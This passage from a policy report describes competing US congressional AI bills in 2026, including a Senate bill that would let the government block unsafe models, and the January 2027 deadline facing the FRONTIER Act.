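The FRONTIER Act also has competition from other AI bills, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in the two chambers. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would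 let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Cruz had canceled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes in the next four weeks, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to correct the text.
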